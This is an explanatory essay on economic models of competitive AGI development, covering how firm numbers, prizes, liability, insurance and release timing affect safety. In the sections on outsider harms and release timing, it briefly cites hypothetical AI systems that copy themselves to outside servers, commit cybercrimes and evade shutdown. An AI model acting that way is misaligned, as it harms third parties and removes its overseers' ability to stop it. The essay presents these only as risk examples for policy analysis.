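In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race between firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises its chance of being first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of "doom", or existential catastrophe, but delays AGI.

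They find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms leads the firms to devote a larger share of it to speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in disaster.

A much simpler contest helps show why. Suppose the firms in an industry have equal shares of 90,000 chips, and each firm splits its chips between speed and safety. A firm's chance of winning equals its share of the chips the industry uses for speed. If it wins, its chance of avoiding disaster equals the fraction of its own chips it uses for safety. It gains nothing unless it wins safely.

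| | Two firms | Five firms |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per firm | 45,000 | 18,000 |
| Fraction used for speed | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| Total chips used for speed | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| Chance of avoiding disaster | 67% | 56% |

A firm's chance of winning depends on its share of the chips the industry uses for speed. When a firm adds chips, it also raises the industry total, which offsets part of its gain. The offset is larger for a firm with a larger share. With two equal firms, using 1% more chips for speed raises a firm's chance of winning by about 0.5% of its previous value. With five, the increase is about 0.8%, so each firm has a stronger reason to move chips away from safety.

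### Racing when AGI is worth less than nothing

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of firms. Below it, firms expect to benefit from achieving AGI. Above it, the risk is so high that achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, but they race anyway.

Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it joined the race, so it might as well join and hope to win. She and Bueno de Mesquita both work at UChicago Harris, a policy school.

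Suppose five equally fast firms are racing to build AGI, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If there is no disaster, the winner gains 100 points and the others gain nothing. A disaster takes 150 points from every firm. Even the winner therefore loses 25 points on average, so all five firms would be better off if nobody built AGI.

But each firm can only decide for itself. If it stays in the race, its 10% chance of winning safely is worth 10 points, and it expects to lose 75 from its share of the possible disaster, for a net loss of 65. If it leaves and the others continue, it still expects to lose 75 and has no chance of the prize. Each of the five firms therefore does better by staying while the others race, so racing is a Nash equilibrium.

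This example assumes that the risk stays at 50% when one firm leaves. If its departure lowered the risk to 40%, the firm would expect to lose only 60 points by leaving, and it would do better to quit. A small firm among many is unlikely to lower the risk that much by leaving, but the market leader might.

An executive can therefore believe that AGI is a bad bet and still spend billions building it. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that such firms may also support regulation, because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. But we can't tell from the firms' behavior whether there are already too many of them, because in this model they race whether their number is above or below the cutoff.

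The cutoff also determines whether extra resources for each firm raise or lower the risk of disaster, though AGI arrives sooner either way. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because developers have room to work on safety alongside capabilities. In a crowded race, extra resources make disaster more likely, presumably because firms use too much of them to keep up with each other. Limiting each firm's chips could therefore reduce the danger in a crowded industry but increase it in one with only two or three developers.

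### How more rivals could reduce the risk

Polborn, one of the three economists, had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), two firms are more dangerous than three, and three are more dangerous than ten.

Each firm chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make its product stronger but may trigger a disaster that hurts everyone. If there is no disaster, the firms compete for a prize, and a stronger product has a better chance of winning. Unlike in the Armstrong model, every firm has a product, and the firm with the loosest restrictions determines the risk for all of them.

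Suppose that winning is worth only a tenth of what a disaster would cost. The contest is so sensitive that making a product 1% stronger raises its odds against an equal rival by about 35%. If the risk rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are, Polborn's formula gives these results for the safest equilibrium:

| Number of firms | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 3 | 39% |
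| 5 | 32% |
| 10 | 21% |

With more firms, a small improvement is less likely to put a firm ahead of all the others, so a firm gains less by loosening its restrictions. Loosening them is still about as dangerous to the firm, because any firm that goes further than the rest raises the risk for everyone, whether or not it wins. In the Armstrong model, by contrast, a firm's carelessness does no harm if it loses the race, so adding firms gives each one less reason to be careful.

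The outcome could be much worse than the table suggests. It is also an equilibrium for every firm to remove all restrictions, because once one has done so, the others can't reduce the risk by keeping theirs. Polborn shows that the number of firms has this effect as long as no firm would gain more from winning than it would lose in a disaster. He also finds that all the firms end up only as cautious as the one that values winning most. If four firms would accept strict limits but the fifth wouldn't, all five end up with the fifth firm's looser limits.

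Which model is closer to reality depends on how a disaster would happen. If the main danger comes from the first system that can improve itself, the winner's safety matters most, as Armstrong and colleagues assume. But systems that lag behind the leader can also be dangerous, and several firms have powerful systems in use today. Polborn's assumption seems more realistic for risks from those systems.

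Adding rivals can raise the industry's total risk even when it makes each lab more cautious. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that each lab races harder as more labs join, provided that the newcomers don't add to the industry's total hazard at a given level of research effort. If each lab instead brings its own fixed hazard, the labs may put a smaller share of their computing power into capability research, but the total risk still rises in his calibrated cases.

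### Would merging firms help?

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. In their model without information, going from five teams to four raises safety from 0.25 to about 0.31 if µ is 1 and enmity is 0.8. Keeping five teams but halving enmity would raise safety to 0.5, so one merger improves safety much less than a large reduction in the prize does.

When capabilities are known, a merger's effect on safety depends on which firms merge. Suppose three firms have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and enmity is again 0.8. The leader is 0.1 ahead and can sustain a safety level of only 0.125. If it merges with the runner-up and their joint capability stays at 0.9, the lead grows to 0.4 and safety can rise to 0.5. But if the two weaker firms merge and reach 0.85 together, the leader faces a stronger rival, so its lead shrinks to 0.05 and safety falls to about 0.06.

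Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more guarded about consolidation, listing it among several policies that can improve welfare in some environments, along with regulation of resources, commitments by firms and a cautious public competitor. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of firms and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities. In Polborn's model, though, reducing the number of firms from five to two would raise the risk from 32% to 42%, and only merging all the firms into one would remove it.

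Even that result depends on Polborn's assumption that a single developer gains nothing from a stronger product because it has no rival to beat. This is unlikely to be true of a real monopoly, which could still earn more from a better product. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, for example, the monopolist keeps developing until the risk outweighs the extra profit. Such a firm would also have little reason to consider the harm to people outside it.

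*Should there be just one western AGI project?* says that combining Western projects would likely reduce racing between them, and suggests that a single project might be easier to protect from theft. But it says it is unclear whether combining them would speed up or slow down the United States relative to China.

Firms could also share the prize without merging. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, under which firms promise to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. If they promise half, and value donated money as much as money they keep, enmity falls by half. A leader with a lead of 0.2 and an initial enmity of 0.8 could then choose a safety level of 0.5 instead of 0.25. The improvement is smaller if the firms care less about the causes.

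Bova and colleagues find that firms often benefit from joining such a scheme, especially when the race is dangerous. But the promise would be hard to enforce if the winner became powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

### How far to trust the assumptions

Race models that assume a single winner may exaggerate the prize for being first. *Neural Network Effects*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, counted at least 14 companies competing in frontier AI models in October 2024. If latecomers do well, developers lose less when a rival wins, so they have less reason to cut back on safety. But a crowded market today doesn't rule out a single winner later, especially if recursive self-improvement makes a lead permanent.

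The models also assume that more safety always means less speed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety work is hard to separate from improvements in product quality. Customers who want reliable software will pay for some precautions, so competition should encourage firms to take them. The paper also warns that this may not extend to catastrophic risks, and cites reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. The models therefore apply best to precautions that customers do not reward.

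A more serious limitation is that firms choose only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes both the Armstrong model and the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues as static games of this kind. A firm in them can't slow down, see whether its rivals follow, and speed up again if they don't. Real firms can, although they may not see everything their rivals do.

The two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can respond in this way. They earn profits throughout the race, and safety research advances at a steady rate. If the risk of disaster is low, they still race. At intermediate risk, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both equilibria, and if the risk is high enough, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm that pauses keeps earning money from the technology it already has, whereas in a race for a single prize it might give up everything by waiting.

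The journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), says its results could guide safer development if they hold in more realistic models. The finding that a prize for being first lowers safety has held up better than the finding about more rivals. Adding rivals can raise or lower safety, depending on what firms know and whether a losing firm can still cause a disaster.

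## How much faster competition makes firms go

The models so far show which way competition pushes a firm, but not how many months it saves or how much risk it adds. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates both for a scenario with three firms. When they race, the firms get through a dangerous stretch of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on research, the same stretch would take 69 months, with about a 6% chance of catastrophe.

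### How the model works

The period Gan calls the takeoff period begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning, and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. All firms have the same amount of computing power, which doubles every six months. Each firm puts 5% of this into safety research, chooses a fixed share for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

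Capability research has diminishing returns, so four times as much computing power only doubles its pace. If a firm spends x% of its computing power on it, the takeoff period lasts T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50/x)

Halving research from 50% to 25% raises T by only about four months, from 18 to 22.1. Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), explains that a slower firm has more computing power by the time it reaches the later stages.

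In the model, using a powerful AI system carries a risk that adds up month by month, and training a stronger one is risky because nobody knows its properties yet. Safety research reduces both risks, and a year of it cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64%. Going slowly gives this research more time, but it also prolongs exposure to systems that are already dangerous. If the firms learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add risk, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

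If any of the three firms has a disaster, all three lose everything they have at stake. Otherwise, each firm keeps a business of a certain value, and one also wins a prize worth three times that value. Arriving early improves a firm's chances of winning the prize, and a firm that arrives a year before two tied rivals wins it 55% of the time.

### What a month of delay is worth

Gan adds up the hazard over the whole period. If the total is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% risk corresponds to a total of about 1.39. The *value of a month* is how much one more month of delay reduces this total. When the firms spend half their computing power on research, it is 0.083, or 8.3% a month. If all three firms took a month longer, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%.

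Suppose each firm's business is worth $100 billion and the prize for winning is $300 billion. Three evenly matched firms can each expect $200 billion if there is no disaster. If one firm finishes a month late, its chance of winning falls from 33.3% to 31.7%, which costs it about $5 billion, or 2.5% of what it expected. It also loses 0.25% through discounting, because it waits longer for the money. The delay makes its own development safer, but the firm produces only a third of the industry's hazard. The delay therefore removes 2.8% of that hazard, instead of the 8.3% it would remove if the firm produced all of it.

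| Effect on the firm's expected payoff | It delays alone | All three delay |
|---|---|---|
| Less hazard | +2.8% | +8.3% |
| Later payoff | −0.25% | −0.25% |
| Worse odds of winning the prize | −2.5% | 0 |
| Total | About 0 | About +8% |

The race continues at this speed because a firm gains nothing by delaying alone. If all three firms delay together, their odds of winning stay the same and each firm is better off. A common rule that maximized their joint payoff would keep slowing them down until another month removed only 0.25% of the hazard. A racing firm requires a reduction 33 times as large to wait another month.

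The table counts only the firms' own losses, and Gan's common rule is the one that would be best for the three firms. A government that also counted deaths or damage among the public would probably want them to go slower still, but it would also have to consider what people lose by waiting for better AI.

### Racing compared with a common rule

These are the main results when racing carries a 75% risk. The duration in the second row comes from Gan's formula.

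| | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing firms | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each firm counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Arriving early doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

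Research continues even at a 0.06% share of computing power, because that power grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months. By the end, 0.06% of it is more than a firm's entire stock at the beginning. Gan assumes that firms keep expanding at this rate however slowly their models improve, which is doubtful. If they bought fewer chips, the period would last even longer at the same research share.

The last row may be the most useful for policy, since few governments would delay firms for more than four extra years. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American AI development stopped. With a one-year limit on delay, Gan's common rule still lowers the risk by 28 percentage points, but the remaining risk is nearly one in two.

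The number of firms also has a large effect, even if the industry's hazard at a given research share stays the same. Two racing firms would spend 11% of their computing power on research and run a 53% risk. Four or five would spend 95%, the most the model allows, and run an 81% risk.

### How much of the gap comes from the prize

Competition raises the risk from about 6% to 75%. Gan attributes part of this increase to the contest for the prize and the rest to the hazard externality, the part of the hazard that falls on the other firms.

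If arriving early stopped helping a firm win, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%. That is 91% of the total reduction from removing both this contest and the hazard externality, which leaves only 9% for the externality. These shares depend on which is removed first. If each firm first had to count all the hazard it adds, perhaps because it had to compensate its rivals for it, the risk would fall from 75% to 33%. That step would account for 61% of the reduction, and ending the contest afterward would account for the other 39%. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65%.

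The order matters because the two forces, the prize and the externality, multiply each other. A racing firm gains 2.75% by arriving a month sooner, 2.5% from the prize and 0.25% from discounting. Because it counts only a third of the hazard to the industry, it keeps speeding up until that hazard reaches three times its gain, or about 8.3%. Without the prize, it would stop at three times 0.25%, or 0.75%, and if it counted the whole hazard, it would stop at 2.75%. Removing either force therefore slows the firms a great deal.

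The prize matters less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% risk at racing speed, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%. Removing the contest first closes 69% of this smaller gap, and removing it second closes 20%, for an average of 44%. The prize therefore causes most of the danger only at some levels of risk and under some ways of counting. Still, in both versions of the exercise, a policy that dealt with either force alone could remove much of the risk.

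### When only one firm slows down

Gan then lets one firm restrict its research while the other two choose their best responses:

| Restrained firm's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one firm is restrained | Risk if all three are | Share of the common rule's benefit that one firm achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

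If one firm in three is careful, that achieves a little less than a third of the benefit, mostly because that firm's own development becomes safer. In the first row, this alone would lower the risk to about 61%. The two rivals also slow down, which lowers it to 57%. They slow down because each now expects to win about half the time instead of a third, so each has more to lose in a disaster.

How rivals respond to a slowdown can depend on the size of the prize. Gan finds that when one of three firms slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize is more than three times the value of each firm's business, but speed up if it is less. In his main scenario, the prize is exactly three times that value, so a slight slowdown by one firm has no effect on the others.

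For the restrained firm, the cost is severe. In the first row its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%. With the same $100 billion business and $300 billion prize, Gan's formula gives a firm these expected payoffs, in billions of dollars, if the only options are a 50% research share and a 0.06% share:

| | Both rivals go slowly | Both rivals race |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm goes slowly** | 159 | 34 |
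| **Firm races** | 224 | 48 |

The three firms in Gan's model face a prisoner's dilemma, so they would break a voluntary promise to go slowly, even though each would more than triple its payoff if all of them kept it. However, they choose one research share for the whole period, unlike the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, so the model may underestimate what promises could achieve.

Anthropic's conduct fits the model in one respect, since it plans a shorter delay on its own than it wants for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. With Gan's numbers, arriving 14 days late would lower a firm's chance of winning from 33.3% to about 32.5%, and arriving 90 days late would lower it to about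 28.5%. The loss would be greater if the firm had to wait with each new model, but it would disappear if its rivals waited too.

### More safety research without a speed limit

Governments could require more safety research and leave speed to the firms. If every firm had to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing firms would raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for customers, and the risk would fall to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1%.

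The firms speed up because a delay removes less hazard when development is safer. They also speed up if safety research becomes more productive. A 25% improvement would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the firms kept the same speed, but because they race faster, the risk falls only to 66%. This is also why Gan expects the White House Accord, which covers safety controls and audits, to leave the race as fast as before.

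### Publishing every finding

In Gan's model, the race would disappear if all three firms immediately published everything they learned about making AI more capable. They would then work from the same knowledge and reach each stage together, so none could improve its odds by doing more research.

Publication also removes the hazard externality. When a firm works alone, it gets the whole benefit of its earlier arrival but counts only a third of the hazard. When it publishes, its work brings everyone's arrival forward by a third as much and raises the shared hazard in the same proportion. Each firm then faces the same ratio of benefit to hazard as the whole industry, so the firms choose the same average speed as under the common rule, without anyone setting a limit.

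In practice, publication would be less complete. If firms published their findings three months late, each could keep a lead of up to three months, and some of the competition would return. They could also keep some research private. Each would like to read its rivals' discoveries while hiding its own, so someone would have to enforce the requirement to publish. Gan's model also leaves out foreign firms, which could use whatever the American firms published.

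AI Futures Project thinks publishing all AI research is less attractive if the United States does it alone than as part of an international deal, although this depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the secrets anyway. For a domestic rule, it proposes publishing only safety research. Firms would have to devote at least 5% of their computing power to safety research at first, and perhaps 25% later.

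The purpose is to stop firms from passing off capability research as safety work. A firm that tried would pay the full cost and share the results with its competitors. But firms might keep their best code and methods out of published safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant to the systems they are meant to make safe. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests letting firms withhold some code, such as any that reveals how a model is built.

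### How much the model assumes

The 18 months, the 75% risk and the three firms all come from AI Futures Project, which gave them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard it is to make AI safe. AI Futures Project also estimated that strict regulation could cut the risk to about 40%. Gan assumes that the 40% describes a 12-month pause at the beginning, and uses it to work out how much safety research reduces the hazard. The 69 months and the 6% depend on these quantities, which nobody has measured.

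Gan also assumes that racing firms spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, and sets the effect of an early arrival on the prize to produce that share. At that share, the value of a month is 8.3%. Discounting and the hazard externality explain only 0.75%, so the contest has to account for the other 7.5%. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for firms to race at this speed, if its other assumptions are right, but not whether the contest is that strong.

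One of those assumptions is a discount rate of 3% a year. Investors in a risky company usually want a much higher return. At 12% a year, discounting and the externality would account for about 3 percentage points of the 8.3%, and the contest would have to account for only 5.3. The size of the prize matters too. If it made up a quarter of the industry's total value instead of half, and head starts counted for as much as before, firms would spend only 8.4% on research and the risk would be 49%.

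The 50% share is plausible for current spending. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, and at most 27% to serving paying customers. The 66% includes safety research and ordinary internal use of Claude, so the share for capability research alone could be close to Gan's 50%. But the estimate covers only one firm before the takeoff period begins, and a firm without rivals might also spend heavily on research.

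The same accounts show that Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in those six months and spent $2.4 billion on computing power to serve paying customers. In Gan's model, firms earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period, so doing more research doesn't reduce their sales. This is why four of them would spend 95% on research and leave no computing power for customers. Real firms would lose revenue by doing this, so they would have a strong reason to stop well before that point.

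### Where the fit fails

If the takeoff period at this research share is shorter than about 13 months, a 50% share is not an equilibrium at any strength of contest. The same total risk is then spread over fewer months, so each month is more dangerous and a firm avoids more risk by finishing quickly. With a nine-month period, a firm whose rivals spend 50% does better by slowing almost to zero or by racing as fast as it can than by matching them.

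This is a problem with fitting the model to 50%, and it doesn't mean that short periods end the race. If the contest is as strong as in the main scenario, firms facing a nine-month period spend 95% on research, finish in seven months and run a 77% risk. The problem affects realistic cases, since the median forecasts Gan cites for this period range from 9 to 18 months.

The fit also fails if the risk at racing speed is below about 12%. At a risk of 10%, the value of a month is only 0.63%. That is less than the 0.75% that discounting and the externality already account for, so firms would spend more than half their computing power on research even if arriving early didn't help them win the prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%. Gan argues that the risk in his model should be higher than general estimates of the danger from AI, because the model assumes a full-speed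 takeoff. If someone still puts the risk at 10%, the contest isn't needed to explain why firms go this fast.

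## When competition makes firms more careful

Unlike the firms in Gan's model, a real developer has customers, who can switch to a rival if its product is unsafe. The developer may also have to pay damages and may struggle to win new business. If these losses exceed what it would gain from an early release, it will finish its tests even if no law or agreement requires it to.

Suppose a developer could earn an extra $50 million by releasing a model a month early, but this would raise the chance of a serious failure from 2% to 10%. If a failure would cost it $1 billion in lost sales, the added risk costs $80 million on average, which is more than the gain, so the developer does better to wait. Competition strengthens this incentive, because a monopolist would lose fewer sales after the same failure if its customers had no rival to switch to.

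### Harms that buyers can see

AI customers can quickly punish a developer for a faulty product. Many adopt new models within months, and they could probably leave a faulty one just as fast.

Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives the example of chatbots that invent company policies. Such errors keep banks and other cautious customers from using AI for their most important work, so a developer that eliminated the errors would gain a large advantage. Trout also cites the legal scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who claim that market forces can partly or even wholly replace liability as a reason to make products safe. In some economic models, firms selling very similar products even spend too much on safety, because each uses it to take customers from the others.

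*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds a similar effect among companies that build on the same AI model. For example, travel agencies might all use one supplier's chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Each agency can pay for extra safety training, which lowers its expected losses from accidents and lets it sell more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. Because it ignores the loss to its rivals, it generally spends more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit.

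Tsoy's formulas give the following results if the agencies offer fairly similar services, do the extra training themselves, and halve their accident costs each time they double their safety data:

| Safety data behind each agency's chatbot | Two agencies | Five agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the amount that maximizes industry profit | 29% more | 91% more |
| Compared with the amount that is best for firms and customers together | 6% less | 9% more |
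| Compared with a market of two agencies | Same | 20% less |

More competition increases overspending relative to the industry's interest but lowers the amount each agency spends, because each earns less. The second row also understates the case for safety because this measure leaves out the direct harm accidents do to customers.

Frontier developers are in the position of the chatbot's supplier, and the results for suppliers are less encouraging. The supplier in Tsoy's main model doesn't pay for accidents but still invests in safety, because it can charge more for a safer model. It may invest too little, since it pays the full cost and its customers keep part of the benefit. That model has only one supplier and excludes catastrophic risks, so we can learn little from it about a race between frontier developers.

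### When the victims are outsiders

Customers have less reason to punish a developer for harm to others. If the failure in the earlier example hurt only outsiders and the developer's customers stayed, it would still gain the $50 million from releasing early but would no longer expect to lose $80 million.

Trout distinguishes product accidents, which harm customers, from non-product accidents, which harm third parties. One of his examples of the latter is a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits serious cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The break-in at Hugging Face was a milder case. Customers may dislike such conduct, but they have little reason to switch if their own service works well.

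Lawsuits can make a developer pay for harm to outsiders if the victims can trace the harm to that developer. This may be difficult when several companies' AI systems contributed.

Markets put less pressure on firms to prevent rare disasters, even when customers would be among the victims. In most years, a developer that eliminates a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of disaster will have the same safety record as one that does nothing, so buyers can't easily tell which deserves a higher price. Managers may also neglect such risks because they often stay in their jobs for only a few years and have to satisfy investors every quarter.

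Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted AI safety research to be prioritized more. Fewer chose "much more" when the examples of safety research included preventing biased decisions. Trout takes this as a sign that developers particularly neglect catastrophic risks. But the survey measured researchers' opinions, not what the firms spend.

Trout reports that reputation also motivates firms less when they have more competitors or sell more similar products, presumably because they have less profit to lose. After a major disaster, the public might blame the whole industry. Trout compares this to the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in the United States. A careful developer could then lose business because of a rival's mistake, and the rival would bear only part of the damage to the industry's reputation.

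### When the damage exceeds what a firm can pay

A company can't pay more in damages than it has. For example, a developer might have $5 billion in assets and a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $20 billion in damage. It could eliminate this risk for $10 million a year. The precaution would prevent $20 million in expected damage each year, but the developer would save only $5 million, because it can't lose more than $5 billion. It therefore has no financial reason to pay for the precaution. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Trout cites strong evidence of this effect from environmental liability.

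Trout used mid-2025 figures to estimate which AI companies could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, but many start-ups probably couldn't. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic has since raised four times that amount by selling shares, so a $20 billion judgment is now a more credible threat to it. But the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Amodei fears would still exceed what it raised.

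Compulsory insurance could help if insurers can judge how careful a firm is. In the example, an insurer covering the full $20 billion might charge $20 million a year for the risk. If it dropped this charge once the developer took the precaution, the developer would save $20 million by spending $10 million. Existing policies rarely have this effect for AI disasters, because they cap each claim at a low amount and exclude events such as the failure of critical infrastructure.

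But higher premiums don't remove the prize for being first. If a firm could already pay for all the harm it caused, a premium equal to the expected damage wouldn't change its choice. Insurers would have to do more, such as funding safety research or refusing to cover firms that skip certain tests. They have some reason to do this because they lose money when disasters happen and don't care which developer wins the race. But insurers also compete, and critics cite cases in which they underpriced risks to gain customers or accepted box-ticking instead of real precautions.

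Trout suggests making insurance compulsory only for catastrophic risks, ideally through a specialized insurer owned by the developers it covers. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but the company didn't fund the research.

Trout thinks the race for market share is a bigger problem than judgment-proofness. He doubts that Altman or Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. This is only an intuition, but a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, which he applies to AI start-ups, gives it some support. In that model, firms that are more likely to go bankrupt from an accident than from poor sales may take more care than is efficient. Firms that worry mainly about poor sales take even less care than their limited assets would suggest. A start-up that needs rapid growth to keep its investors is probably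 closer to the second case.

### Releasing early to keep a lead

Even if firms pay for accidents, competition can affect when they release their products. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can each release an AI product now or test it first and release it later. It finds that competition can make firms release earlier or later than would maximize their joint profit.

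As an example of early release, suppose a safe product earns $100 million a year if only one firm sells it. An unsafe one costs its maker $100 million in the first year, and the maker then withdraws it. Each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe, but a year of testing would show for certain whether it is. If both firms sell at once, they split the profits or losses equally. If one releases a safe product a year before the other, it keeps 80% of the market in the second year.

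A firm that releases its product now, while its rival waits, loses $10 million on average in the first year, since a 45% chance of earning $100 million doesn't make up for a 55% chance of losing it. The firms would earn most in total if both waited. Over the two years, each firm's average payoff in millions of dollars is:

| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **Unrelated technology: firm waits** | 34.9 | 28.8 |
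| **Unrelated technology: firm releases now** | 31.0 | 29.9 |
| **Same technology: firm waits** | 22.5 | 9.0 |
| **Same technology: firm releases now** | 26.0 | 17.5 |

If the technologies are unrelated, this is an assurance game, and a firm should wait if it is at least 22% sure that its rival will wait too. If the technologies are the same, it is a prisoner's dilemma, and both firms release too early.

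Similar technology has this effect because a head start matters only if both products turn out to be safe. Otherwise, a firm with a safe product has the second-year market to itself even if it waited. Two unrelated products are both safe about 20% of the time, so a head start that raises a firm's share from 50% to 80% is worth about $6 million on average. Two products with the same technology are both safe 45% of the time, which makes the head start worth $13.5 million, more than the $10 million a firm loses by releasing first.

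Choi and colleagues use "fear of missing out" to describe firms releasing early only because they expect their rivals to do so. This happens partly because a firm that releases alongside its rival in the first year bears only half of that year's expected loss.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

A firm can also learn from a rival's release. If two products share the same technology and one causes an accident, the other firm learns that its own product is unsafe. If the first product works well, the other firm can enter the market with confidence. This gives each firm a reason to let the other take the risk of releasing first.

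Suppose now that both products use the same technology and have a 60% chance of being unsafe. Testing misses a quarter of unsafe products, and an early firm keeps only 60% of the market. The other figures stay the same, and each firm's average payoff in millions of dollars is:

| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm waits** | 6.9 | 16.0 |
| **Firm releases now** | 4.0 | 10.0 |

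The firms are again in a prisoner's dilemma, but here each does better by waiting, whatever its rival does. If the rival releases, the firm that waits avoids the first-year risk and learns whether its own product is safe. But if both wait, neither learns anything from the other, and they have to rely on tests that may miss a danger. Each then gets $6.9 million, although each would get $10 million if both released now.

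If the technologies were unrelated, a firm would learn nothing about its own product from its rival's release. With these numbers, both firms releasing now and both waiting would then each be an equilibrium. Similar technology can therefore make either problem worse. Choi and colleagues find that this is generally true, although high similarity can sometimes make waiting less of a problem.

Waiting may benefit the public even when the firms lose by it. If a safe product also gave customers $100 million a year in benefits beyond what they paid, society would be better off with both firms waiting whenever an unsafe product did more than about $237 million in total damage. Choi and colleagues likewise find that when potential damage is large and both periods matter about equally, society does best if neither firm releases in the first period.

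### When firms rush and when they wait

The chance that a product is unsafe strongly affects which problem occurs. If a safe product earns as much as an unsafe one costs its maker, and an early firm keeps 80% of the market, the results of Choi and colleagues imply these ranges:

| Chance that a product is unsafe | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | Both release now, which maximizes their joint profit |
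| 50% to 62% | Both may release too early |
| 62% to 73% | Too few may release now |
| Above 73% | Both wait, which maximizes their joint profit |

In the middle two ranges, the outcome also depends on how good the tests are and how similar the technologies are. If an early firm kept only 60% of the market, the boundary between rushing and waiting would fall from 62% to 55%. The ranges in the table apply if firms choose the more profitable equilibrium when there are two. If they don't, fear of missing out could cause early releases at higher risks too.

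All these ranges depend on how much an accident costs the firm. If an unsafe product cost its maker only $10 million, both firms would release immediately unless the chance that the product was unsafe was above 91%. A firm that can't pay for the damage, or whose victims can't identify it, may therefore release a product that is very likely to be dangerous.

Higher liability could also stop the race in the earlier example without any change in technology. If the cost of an unsafe product rose from $100 million to more than about $131 million, each firm would do better to wait, whatever its rival did. Reducing the early firm's market share from 80% to below 61% would have the same effect.

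Choi and colleagues recommend setting liability first and then reducing the advantage of moving early. For a single firm, the right liability can be less than the full damage, because the firm doesn't receive all the benefits of a safe product. If customers gain as much as the firm, the firm should pay half the damage. To reduce the advantage of moving early, they suggest public support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This could backfire if many firms build on the same model and share its flaws. Where these measures aren't enough, they support direct regulation of risky releases.

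Frontier developers probably face more pressure to rush than to wait. Many use similar methods. Choi and colleagues also expect an early lead to grow as users provide data, customers become reluctant to switch, and AI helps build its successors. Leads have been short so far, but if recursive self-improvement made a lead permanent, a developer would have little reason to let a rival go first.

Learning from a rival's release also requires that an accident be visible and that the product's developer can withdraw it afterward, as Choi and colleagues assume. This is plausible for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but much less so for a system that has copied itself to other companies' servers, because the developer might be unable to shut it down by the time rivals learned it was dangerous.

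## How leads, catching up and pauses change the race

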